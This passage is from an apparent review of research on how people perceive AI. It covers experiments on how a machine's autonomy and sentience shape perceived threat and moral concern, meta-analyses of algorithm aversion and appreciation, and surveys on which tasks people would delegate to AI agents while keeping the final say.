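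The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256 people) only sentience. The third (741 people) and fourth (1,451 people) used a two-by-two design, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. About half of the people in both the autonomous and non-autonomous groups read that Corion was sentient, so comparing these groups shows the effect of autonomy separately from that of sentience. The fourth experiment also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience," in case they had clashed with participants' own definitions.

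For the first two experiments, Pauketat's team reported Cohen's d. For the other two they reported F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With N participants in four groups of similar size, F converts approximately to d:

d ≈ 2√[F / (N − 4)]

For example, autonomy affected perceived harm in the third experiment with F = 10.44, so d ≈ 2√(10.44 / 737) ≈ 0.24. The table gives all the effects as d, with "n.s." for those that were not statistically significant.

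| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion's perceived autonomy | 3.20 | 3.32 | 2.55 | 1.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Corion's perceived sentience | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 2.55 |
| Corion's mind in general | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
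| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Support for bans | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | 0.30 | −0.15 | n.s. |

### Autonomy and threat

Autonomy slightly increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. In the first, the difference was about half a point on the seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then in 53 to 58 percent of random pairs, depending on the experiment, the person who had read about an autonomous Corion would see AI as more harmful than the person who had not. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

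Sentience increased perceived harm in the second experiment but not in the two larger ones that followed. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may have changed how people reacted, or that people normally assume a sentient machine is also autonomous. The ratings of Corion's autonomy support the second explanation. The second experiment did not specify whether Corion was autonomous, and people who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy much higher (d = 1.64). When the later experiments specified whether it was autonomous, sentience raised perceived autonomy by only about 0.4 and no longer increased perceived harm. The original result could also have been a chance finding in a small sample.

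Seeing more mind in a machine does not seem enough to make it threatening. In the third and fourth experiments, sentience increased the amount of mind people saw in Corion about three times as much as autonomy did, but only autonomy increased perceived harm. This is the best evidence in these experiments that fear of machines and sympathy for them do not simply come from the same perception of mind.

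The autonomous Corion abandoned its assigned work, so participants may have reacted to its disobedience more than to its ability to work alone. An earlier paper, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), also defined autonomy partly as the ability to disobey. Participants in the US watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow them. The first group felt more threatened by robots in general and more negative about them.

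Perceived threats to human identity and perceived threats to jobs, resources and safety both statistically explained part of the change in attitudes, and the practical threats often explained more. This suggests that people worry about practical consequences at least as much as about human uniqueness. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the feelings of threat, so people who already disliked robots may have been more willing to agree that robots would take jobs.

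Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, studied threat in a more direct encounter. In a laboratory, 125 people interacted with a virtual reality figure that they took to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Situational control and people's attitudes about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. The results fit the idea that immediate worries about control and abstract worries about human uniqueness both contribute to feeling threatened. But these are correlations, and an anxious person might report less control, more threat and more aversion without any of these causing the others.

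People can also trust a machine more when they believe it can plan and act. In the experiments in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played two economic games with bots. In the Dictator Game, one player decides alone how much money to share. The Trust Game works like the investment game. One experiment varied the written description of the bot's agency and its capacity for experience. Perceived experience made people more generous, and perceived agency made them more trusting.

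This may be consistent with the findings on threat. Trust in that game requires some agency, because a partner who cannot make decisions cannot choose to repay anyone. The frightening robots in the video had a more specific kind of agency, the ability to ignore the people in charge of them. A person could reasonably want a machine to plan well but not to choose its own goals.

Survey results from Sweden fit this distinction. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 people to imagine one of six robots, such as a surgical robot or a companion, and say how much of each of 12 mental abilities they wanted it to have. For abilities such as planning, logical reasoning and explaining decisions, the average answer ranged from 58.5 out of 100 for the cleaning robot to 75.6. For abilities such as feeling happiness, pain or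 panic, it ranged from 24.9 to 41.6, and was highest for the companion. None of the abilities involved disregarding instructions.

Many participants nevertheless found the idea of robot feelings frightening. Of the 84 people who left relevant comments, 46 wanted a robot without emotions, and one wrote that robots with an emotional life "stop being robots at that point." Perhaps these people expected feelings to make a robot less obedient, as those who read about a sentient Corion in the second experiment may have. Others seemed to dislike the obligations that would follow. One person wondered how much emotion anyone would want to give a cleaning robot when "in practice, you own it like a slave." That objection to building sentient machines comes from sympathy rather than fear. Most participants were students, and more than three-quarters were aged 18 to 25.

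There is also weak evidence that a machine's autonomy makes people feel torn about it. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German university students read different descriptions of a robot called VIVA. Those who read about a highly autonomous VIVA reported feeling more conflicted about it, but they did not list more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in felt conflict was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

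### Sentience, autonomy and moral concern

In the third and fourth experiments on Corion, sentience increased moral concern more than autonomy did, as Gray, Gray and Wegner's account predicts. Autonomy also increased moral concern, perhaps because people take independent action as a sign of feeling. In the first experiment, where the text did not specify whether Corion could feel, autonomy raised its perceived sentience (d = 1.30) and raised the belief that AI deserves good treatment by 0.44. When the text did specify this, autonomy's effect on perceived sentience fell to about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its effect on the belief about good treatment roughly halved.

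This comparison across experiments is uncertain because the first one was small, and its effect on good treatment could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The fourth experiment provides better evidence. Participants showed the least moral concern when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, but they showed no clearly greater concern when it was both than when it was only one. Autonomy therefore mattered mainly when Corion could not feel, and a second reason to care about AI seems to have added little once people already had one.

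One possible explanation for this result is that people did not fully believe the text when it said that an assistant that pursues its own interests has no feelings. Another is that they may think something with its own goals deserves some consideration even if it feels nothing, much as a person might object to thwarting someone's plans even when this causes no pain. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment suggested that perceived mental capacities account for some of the moral concern, but it could not distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign what people perceived.

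Autonomy is thus the better candidate for a shared cause of perceived threat and moral concern, because it increases both. On average, people who read about an autonomous Corion became slightly more worried about AI and slightly more willing to treat it well.

### Which features earn the most concern?

Corion varied in only two respects, but real machines differ in many. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared 11 features in a conjoint experiment, a method from marketing that varies many features of a product at once to estimate how much each affects people's choices. Each of 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. A table listed seven of the 11 features for each being, with the level of each feature chosen at random. For example, one being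 might express emotions "to a great extent" and have no physical body, while the other expressed none and had a robot-like body.

The effects below show, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a being with the feature. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they compare beings that have the feature "to a great extent" with beings that have it "not at all."

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
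|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | 8.4 |

People also chose beings made for social companionship more often than those made for scientific experiments, business or entertainment, by 8 to 12 points.

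Expressing emotions had twice the effect of autonomy, which again suggests that people care more about signs of feeling than about independence. The comparison with intelligence is less clear because every being had at least some intelligence, so the 8.4 points measure only the step from "somewhat" to "a great extent." The same step in expressing emotions added 12.0 points, so intelligence may matter more than its place at the bottom of the table implies.

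The large effect of moral judgement is harder to explain, because Gray, Gray and Wegner's account links such abilities to responsibility, not to moral concern. Ladak and colleagues point out that four of the five strongest features concern how well an AI behaves toward people. They suggest that people see AI as a threat to their resources, identity and survival, and so extend moral concern to an AI only to the extent that it shows good intentions. If so, fear of AI would limit sympathy for it, which would be another connection between the two attitudes.

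The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure threat. People may care more about the good than the bad even when nobody is in danger, as when they feel sorrier for a kind person than a cruel one after an accident. Moral judgement may also make a machine seem more human. When the researchers asked 20 other people about their choices, almost half mentioned features that made the beings seem human. If people were mainly excluding dangerous machines, the step from no moral judgement to some should matter most, but it added 11.3 points, while the step from some to a great deal added 12.4. A better test would keep a machine's feelings the same and vary only whether it wishes people well.

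The percentages also measure only relative concern. Participants had to pick one being from each pair, so someone who saw nothing wrong with harming any machine would still have made 13 choices. Such a person might have picked the more human-like being because nothing else distinguished the two.

### Why the pooled effects look so large

Pauketat and colleagues combined the results of their four experiments and found fairly large average effects of d = 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages do not mean that the descriptions changed people's attitudes by that much, because they cover 42 effects across seven outcomes, three of which are ratings of Corion's own mind. They also include the checks on whether people who had read that Corion was autonomous rated it as autonomous.

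The first experiment shows how much this matters. The simple average over all seven outcomes is:

(3.20 + 1.30 + 1.47 + 0.44 + 0.33 + 0.28 + 0.12) / 7 ≈ 1.02

For the four attitudes toward AI in general, it is:

(0.44 + 0.33 + 0.28 + 0.12) / 4 ≈ 0.29

In the second experiment, the corresponding averages for sentience are 1.12 and 0.28. Sentience therefore has a larger pooled effect mainly because it had a larger effect on how much mind people saw in Corion. Part of that difference comes from the measure, since the scale for mind in general covers having feelings, which were already part of the sentience description of Corion.

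The attitudes may also have changed less because they were about robots and AI as a whole, while the mind ratings were about Corion, which people had just read about. Most people already had opinions about robots and AI, and one story about one assistant is little reason to change them. A question about Corion itself, such as whether it was wrong to make it work overtime, might have produced larger effects.

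Neither description consistently changed support for bans on advanced AI. Sentience increased it in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no detectable effect in the fourth. Autonomy had no significant effect in any of them, although people who saw AI as more harmful were clearly more in favour of bans (the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58). This is less puzzling than it seems. If the whole correlation in the fourth experiment reflected an effect of perceived harm on support for bans, the expected effect of autonomy would be:

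0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06

Even 1,451 participants are too few to distinguish an effect that small from zero. The questions also covered unusual proposals, such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans," which have little to do with an office assistant. Złotowski and colleagues did find more opposition to robotics research, perhaps because their participants watched moving robots and learned that the machines could ignore commands.

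### Fictional machines and online samples

Experimenters can tell people in writing that a machine feels, but no real machine can prove that it does. In Wieringa and colleagues' experiments, people who read that the robot George could detect and show emotions still mostly doubted that it could feel pain. Those who read that Corion had moods and emotions rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 6 for those who read that it had none. Some of them may have believed it, while others may only have repeated what they had read. The Corion experiments therefore show how attitudes might change if people came to think a machine was sentient, but not what would convince them.

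The descriptions also included details beyond the two capacities. The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities," which could suggest surveillance as much as feeling. Everyone read about Corion's unfair treatment at work, and sentience may matter more to people just after reading about a victim. A neutral story could have produced less moral concern, or a smaller difference between the versions.

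To separate the effects of sentience and autonomy, an experiment has to ask people to imagine a machine that feels but cannot act on its own. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that this is the hardest of the four combinations to picture. A calculator has neither capacity, a robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy without sentience, and the android Data in *Star Trek* has both, but the closest example of sentience without autonomy is a computer made of living brain tissue. Some participants may have imagined the sentient machine as autonomous too, which would make the two effects harder to tell apart.

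The participants in both the Corion and the conjoint experiments were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Those in the Corion experiments described themselves as somewhat liberal on average. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but the effects could differ in size among people who are older, more conservative or less used to computers, or in other countries. Ladak's team caution that hypothetical preferences often fail to predict behaviour, as when people say they value privacy and then give it away online. No one in either set of experiments had to obey an autonomous machine or give anything up to protect a sentient one.

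## What the meta-analyses show when studies are pooled

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can show whether a preference found in one laboratory also appears elsewhere, and whether it varies with the task or the machine. In most recent meta-analyses, people respond slightly less favourably to machines than to humans on average, but the results vary widely. In the effects below, a negative number means that people favoured the human.

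### A small average preference for humans

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from experiments in which 76,142 people responded to an AI or to a human in the same role. The average was d = −0.21. To see how small this is, suppose that one randomly chosen person judges the human and another judges the AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, the probability that the first person is more favourable is:

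Φ(0.21 / √2) ≈ 0.56

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two people's ratings varies more than one person's rating does. With no preference, the probability would be 50 percent instead of 56.

The full statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows how much the results differ. The average itself is fairly certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. But the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78, which covers both a very strong preference for humans and a strong preference for AI. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.50, so if they too follow a bell curve, the share of comparisons in which people favour the AI is:

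1 − Φ(0.21 / 0.50) ≈ 0.34

Finding algorithm appreciation in one experiment does not contradict the average, since about a third of comparisons should come out that way.

Some of the variation depends on the type of machine, the field it is used in, and the human it replaces. The average effect was −0.83 for robots, compared with −0.24 for algorithms and −0.22 for AI assistants, although only 13 of the effects concerned robots. The average was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.12 in business operations and management. People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and humans without expertise (0.01). This may help explain why Hüholt and Szech's participants preferred the AI to an unqualified stranger.

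Preferences also depend on what people know about performance. When participants learned that the AI performed worse than the human, the average effect was −0.53, which does not count as algorithm aversion. The average was −0.23 when the two performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better, which is consistent with no preference. But for 275 of the 440 effects, participants were not told how the two compared and had to guess. Anyone who assumed that the AI was worse had a good reason to choose the human.

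Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 468 effects from 82,751 people and also found a less favourable response to AI on average, which they attribute to a kind of prejudice. The effect of −0.23 for equal performance is consistent with prejudice, but people might also doubt that a machine's average accuracy applies to them.

### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025) built a theory around this second possibility in *AI aversion or appreciation?*. They propose that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans and the decision does not require treating them as individuals. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives detecting fraud and sorting large datasets as examples of tasks that meet both conditions. In therapy and job interviews, by contrast, people want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

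Qin and colleagues tested this with 442 effects from 163 studies and 82,078 participants, covering 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). The supplement by Qin and colleagues also reports the four combinations separately, after removing eight extreme results:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
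|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People unsurprisingly prefer whichever option they think is more capable. The more informative result is that people chose humans for personal decisions even where AI seemed better (−0.43), though this estimate comes from only 27 effects. Even in the combination most favourable to AI, the researchers would expect some studies to find a preference for humans.

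Tasks that involve emotion did not show the same pattern. When AI seemed capable, the average effect was 0.18 for more emotional tasks and 0.07 for less emotional ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. When AI seemed less capable, the averages were −0.50 and −0.53, respectively. These results do not support the idea that people reject machines mainly because machines seem emotionless.

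Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier called the worry about personal treatment "uniqueness neglect." A patient may accept that a program diagnoses most people correctly but fear that it will miss what is unusual about their own case. In the experiments, people were less willing to use medical care from an AI and would pay less for it. Those who considered themselves more unique resisted it more. The resistance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the patient, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

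Researchers disagreed about whether three of these experiments showed resistance to AI, because they defined resistance differently. Participants compared two care providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that when the second provider was an AI with a better record than the human, the average answer ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so people preferred the better AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. People preferred a superior provider less strongly when it was an AI than when it was another human, so being a machine counted against it but did not outweigh its better record.

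Longoni's team had also asked people to choose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human or robotic mattered slightly more than accuracy, and both mattered far more than price. But accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 percent, and it might easily have mattered most if the range had been 60 to 95 percent. Participants also differed greatly in how they valued a robotic provider. The average value was −29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2, so if the values follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the robot.

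Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective (open to opinion or intuition) than for tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a test with Facebook advertisements in which people clicked more often on an offer of dating advice from a human than from an algorithm, but showed no such preference for financial advice. The dating algorithm got more clicks when its advertisement presented quantifiable data as the best guide to choosing a partner than when the advertisement was neutral.

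Later evidence for this dividing line is weaker. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the averages for subjective tasks (−0.26) and objective tasks (−0.19) were not significantly different. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and found no systematic preference for answers from humans. Whether the AI took account of people's uniqueness also made no significant difference in Zehnle's data, which counts somewhat against Longoni's explanation. Qin and colleagues' result doesn't independently support either explanation, because their analysis included both 2019 papers.

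### Advice compared with action

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found an average effect of −0.15. They asked whether people judge AI as a tool, by its usefulness, or as an agent, by whether they want it to act for them. The two views sometimes lead to opposite predictions. For example, a tool is handier if it does many things, but people choosing an agent might want a specialist, such as a divorce lawyer for a divorce.

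The researchers estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding 21 others constant. People accepted AI more when it seemed more capable than humans (by 0.48) and when it was general-purpose rather than specialised (by 0.28), which fits the tool view. They accepted it less when it carried out decisions than when it only gave advice (by 0.34), which fits the agent view. The user's involvement in the process had no detectable effect, although the tool view predicts that it would lower acceptance and the agent view predicts that it would raise it. Overall, people seem to judge AI both as a tool and as an agent.

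The gap between advising and acting is the most relevant to ceding control. Zehnle and colleagues found a similar gap, with averages of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. A general wish to decide for oneself does not easily explain this, because people with that wish should also resist a human in the same role. The pooled results therefore suggest some reluctance about machines in particular.

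Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, by contrast, found more willingness to delegate to an AI than to a human. Their participants delegated their own paid task and knew how well the AI and the human performed, whereas much of the pooled research asks people to judge a service, often without that information. Machines that act also tend to do different work from machines that advise, and some of it, such as driving a car, carries a risk of injury that suggesting a film does not. Li's team adjusted for whether a task involved morality, privacy or consequences for others, but not for physical danger.

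### Equal trust, less consideration

Unlike the others, the meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues covers both trust in machines and consideration for them. It pools 468 effects from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In these studies, people dealt one-to-one with a machine or with a human who performed equally well. Zhou and colleagues averaged the effects separately for each of 23 kinds of response, and the table gives the main averages as Hedges' g.

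| Response to a machine, compared with a human | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as acting morally or feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
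| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Feeling that the partner is socially present | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported in ratings | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Sense of one's own agency | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
| Performance on the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

The other 12 responses, including self-disclosure, satisfaction and enjoyment, showed no significant difference, though some of those averages were very imprecise.

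To test whether the non-significant results reflected real similarity, the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. The results were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference between humans and machines than if there was one for trust shown in behaviour, and about 12 times more likely for the sense of agency. For trust measured by ratings, they were only about 3 times more likely, so people may report slightly less trust in machines even if they act on their trust just as often.

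The gap in prosocial behaviour is much larger than the average preference for humans in Zehnle's data. If the measures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a human partner would behave more generously than one with a machine partner about 68 percent of the time. The results for prosocial and moral behaviour were fairly consistent from study to study, although they come from only nine and eight studies, respectively.

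Zhou's team concludes that people value machines as much as they value humans for their usefulness, but less for their own sake. That fits Gray, Gray and Wegner's account, in which people withhold concern from things that seem unable to feel. But sharing less money with a program is weak evidence of indifference to suffering, because a program has no use for money. Most of the empathy experiments described earlier instead tested whether people hesitate to hurt or switch off a machine.

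The experiments with economic games suggested that people trust a partner more when they perceive it as having agency. If so, the equal level of trust is also puzzling, because people saw much less capacity for intentional action in machines than in humans. Perhaps a little agency is enough for trust, or people rely on a machine because they expect it to work and not because they expect it to keep its word.

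People rated machines as less competent even though they performed as well as the humans. Appearance explains some of this. The gap in perceived competence was −0.61 when the machine and the human looked different, but −0.17 and no longer significant when they looked alike. Of the 17 studies of qualities such as rapport and empathy, only four used an autonomous machine. In eight others, a hidden person controlled the machine, so those studies show how people respond to something they believe is a machine, but not whether the machines of the time could have produced the same response on their own.

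### Risky tasks and awkward situations

In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) found that whether people want a human depends on what could go wrong. They analysed 1,191 effects from customer service research and classified tasks by three kinds of risk. Financial advice carries a functional risk, because the result may disappoint. Private tutoring carries a psychological risk, because a wrong answer may hurt the student's self-esteem. Hotel check-in carries a social risk, because bystanders might see the customer struggle.

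The table shows how much less warm and competent people judged machines to be than humans. The figures are standardised path coefficients. In this model they are on the same scale as correlations, so they cannot be compared directly with d.

| Risk | Warmth, without the risk | Warmth, with the risk | Competence, without the risk | Competence, with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
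| Psychological | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Social | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.42 |

When their own self-esteem was at risk, people saw machines as no less competent than humans, perhaps because they did not expect a machine to judge them. This fits Haslam's example of patients who would rather ask an AI about a sexually transmitted disease. People saw machines as less competent than humans when they had an audience, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of using an unfamiliar machine while others watch. If so, the disadvantage should fade as the machines become familiar.

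These explanations are uncertain because the researchers classified the tasks themselves and did not measure whether customers felt at risk. Hotels and tutoring also differ in many other ways. Still, the results show that "high stakes" is too broad a category to predict how people will respond to a machine.

### How well remedies work

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The remedies had an average effect of 0.23. Those that changed the situation rather than the person or the algorithm worked best, averaging 0.55. The most promising remedies included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

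The average remedy effect of 0.23 and the average aversion of 0.21 come from different experiments, so their similar size doesn't show that remedies cancel aversion. Researchers tend to test remedies where they expect aversion, and the same remedy might do little for people who have none. Remedies could also encourage over-reliance. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 onward and found that people sometimes rely too much on faulty AI. Telling them that an algorithm is popular could make this worse.

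### Aversion across the years

Aversion was weaker in more recent studies. The table gives Zehnle and colleagues' averages by year of publication, first for all responses together and then separately for judgements (such as how competent the AI seems), feelings and behaviour. The latest studies are from 2023.

| Years | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.71 |
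| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 (n.s.) | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the last period, people judged AI about as favourably as humans but still felt slightly worse about it. Better machines may have removed doubts about performance while leaving some discomfort. Feelings also became less negative, which fits less well with the idea that people feel more threatened as machines improve.

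The trend is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 43 of the 440 effects date from before 2015, so most of the evidence for a decline comes from comparing the late 2010s with the early 2020s. Researchers also changed what they studied. After the 2019 paper on algorithm appreciation, for instance, some may have looked for situations in which people like AI. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by holding the type of task and machine constant, and acceptance still rose by 0.02 a year, or about 0.2 over a decade. Neither analysis followed the same people over time, so neither can show whether individuals changed their minds or later-born participants replaced earlier ones.

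### Disagreements and gaps in the evidence

The meta-analyses conflict most clearly about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle's team found by far the strongest aversion to robots. Zhou's results are closer to Zehnle's, with a gap in perceived competence of −0.67 for physical machines and −0.23 for virtual ones. The results may differ because the analyses covered different kinds of robots. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates Qin's finding with service robots in restaurants, where little can go wrong. Zehnle's data also included only 13 robot effects, so a few unpopular machines could have lowered the average substantially.

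The findings on human-like features also conflict. Li's team found that these features reduced acceptance by 0.38, but that estimate comes from only 18 effects. In Zehnle's data, aversion was weaker for human-like AI (−0.07) than for other AI (−0.23), though the difference was not significant. Neither analysis can show whether a friendly voice and a nearly human face have the same effect.

It is also unclear whether people show more aversion to AI in their behaviour or in their stated attitudes. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance in behaviour than in attitudes after adjusting for other differences, and Qin's team found less appreciation in behaviour. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela conclude instead that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. In their output, the 67 effects that measured behaviour averaged −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest, and effects from studies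 with incentives averaged −0.16, compared with −0.22. But neither difference was significant, and the average in field studies was slightly more negative than elsewhere.

All of these comparisons include too few realistic studies. Only 7 of Li's 287 effects came from real-world settings, and nine out of ten effects in Zehnle's data came from studies that presented the AI and the human only in writing. This could exaggerate aversion. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the gap in qualities such as rapport and empathy was g = −0.71 for imagined encounters and 0.08 for real ones. People also assigned machines less responsibility in imagined encounters (−0.63), but not significantly less in real ones (−0.19). However, all the imagined encounters in the responsibility studies took place online and all the real ones in laboratories, so the setting might explain the difference in responsibility.

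The meta-analyses are also limited by the age of the machines studied. None of the articles in Qin's analysis appeared after 2022, so it contains almost nothing about people's reactions to ChatGPT or its successors. Zehnle's studies end in 2023 and Zhou's in 2024. Miederer's team searched until November 2025, but only for research on customer service. People who have since used capable chatbots every day might now see AI as better than humans at many more tasks. If Qin's theory is right, they should prefer AI more often for impersonal decisions but still prefer a human doctor or therapist until machines also seem able to treat them as individuals.

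## What surveys say about control and about the moral standing of AI

In most experiments in the meta-analyses, people judged a machine and a human on one kind of task. Survey researchers can ask the same person about many tasks, from booking a flight to coping with distress, and about machines that nobody has built yet. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, which also depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who is asked.

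### Which tasks people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about AI agents, which they defined as programs that can interpret inputs, make decisions and take actions toward a user's goals. They wrote 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task per area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The scale in the table runs from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

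| Area of life | Example of a task | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Looking for explanations of symptoms | 1.95 |
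| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

People wanted the AI to do at least a little of the task in 84 percent of the 2,601 judgements, a lot or all of it in 41 percent, and all of it in 15 percent. They were divided about money, with 17 percent willing to hand over the whole task and 19 percent unwilling to hand over any of it. For mental health, 32 percent wanted no help from AI. The 45 tasks averaged fewer than 60 judgements each, so the survey gives better evidence about areas of life than about particular tasks.

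Trust in the AI was one of the strongest predictors of how much people wanted it to do, even though doubts about its performance should have mattered little because the question assumed that it could do the whole task. With the other factors held constant, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. They also wanted more if they had already used AI for the task (by 0.16 points) or expected it to save them money (by 0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling (by 0.08 per point).

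Suppose one person trusts an AI "a lot" (4) but is extremely worried about losing fulfilment (5), while another trusts it only "a little" (2) and is not worried at all (1). If they are otherwise alike, the expected difference in how much automation they want is:

0.473 × 2 − 0.077 × 4 ≈ 0.64

The more trusting person would still hand over more. The link with fulfilment fits the idea that people keep tasks they take pride in, but the link is weak.

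These are correlations, and in some of them the causation could run the other way. People who like delegating are more likely to have already tried AI for a task. Someone who wants to avoid a chore may also talk themselves into trusting the program that would do it. Similarly, Hüholt and Szech's participants thought more highly of an AI's moral judgement when they could hand it a real decision.

Worries about privacy were high for mental health and money, but they did not predict how much automation people wanted. Privacy may still matter, because if those worries make people trust an AI less, holding trust constant hides part of their effect.

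People were willing to pay for most of the tasks, but usually not much. The median was $10 for a single use and $5 for a monthly subscription, and in 29 percent of cases people would pay nothing for a single use. One answer was $200,000, but nobody had to pay what they offered.

### Keeping the final say

Wheeler's team also asked people who wanted at least a little automation how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66 percent included a request for help or collaboration, 48 percent included a request for the AI to do the task itself, and 26 percent included both. Some people would let an AI do nearly all the work but not make the final decision. One respondent wanted it to find a suitable time with a provider but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

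Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy." It makes sense where checking is easy and mistakes are a nuisance. For example, approving an appointment takes seconds, while finding one can take much longer. Bounded autonomy also resembles Dietvorst's result that far more people chose an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. A researcher who asked only how much of the work people would hand over might wrongly conclude that this person had ceded control of the appointment.

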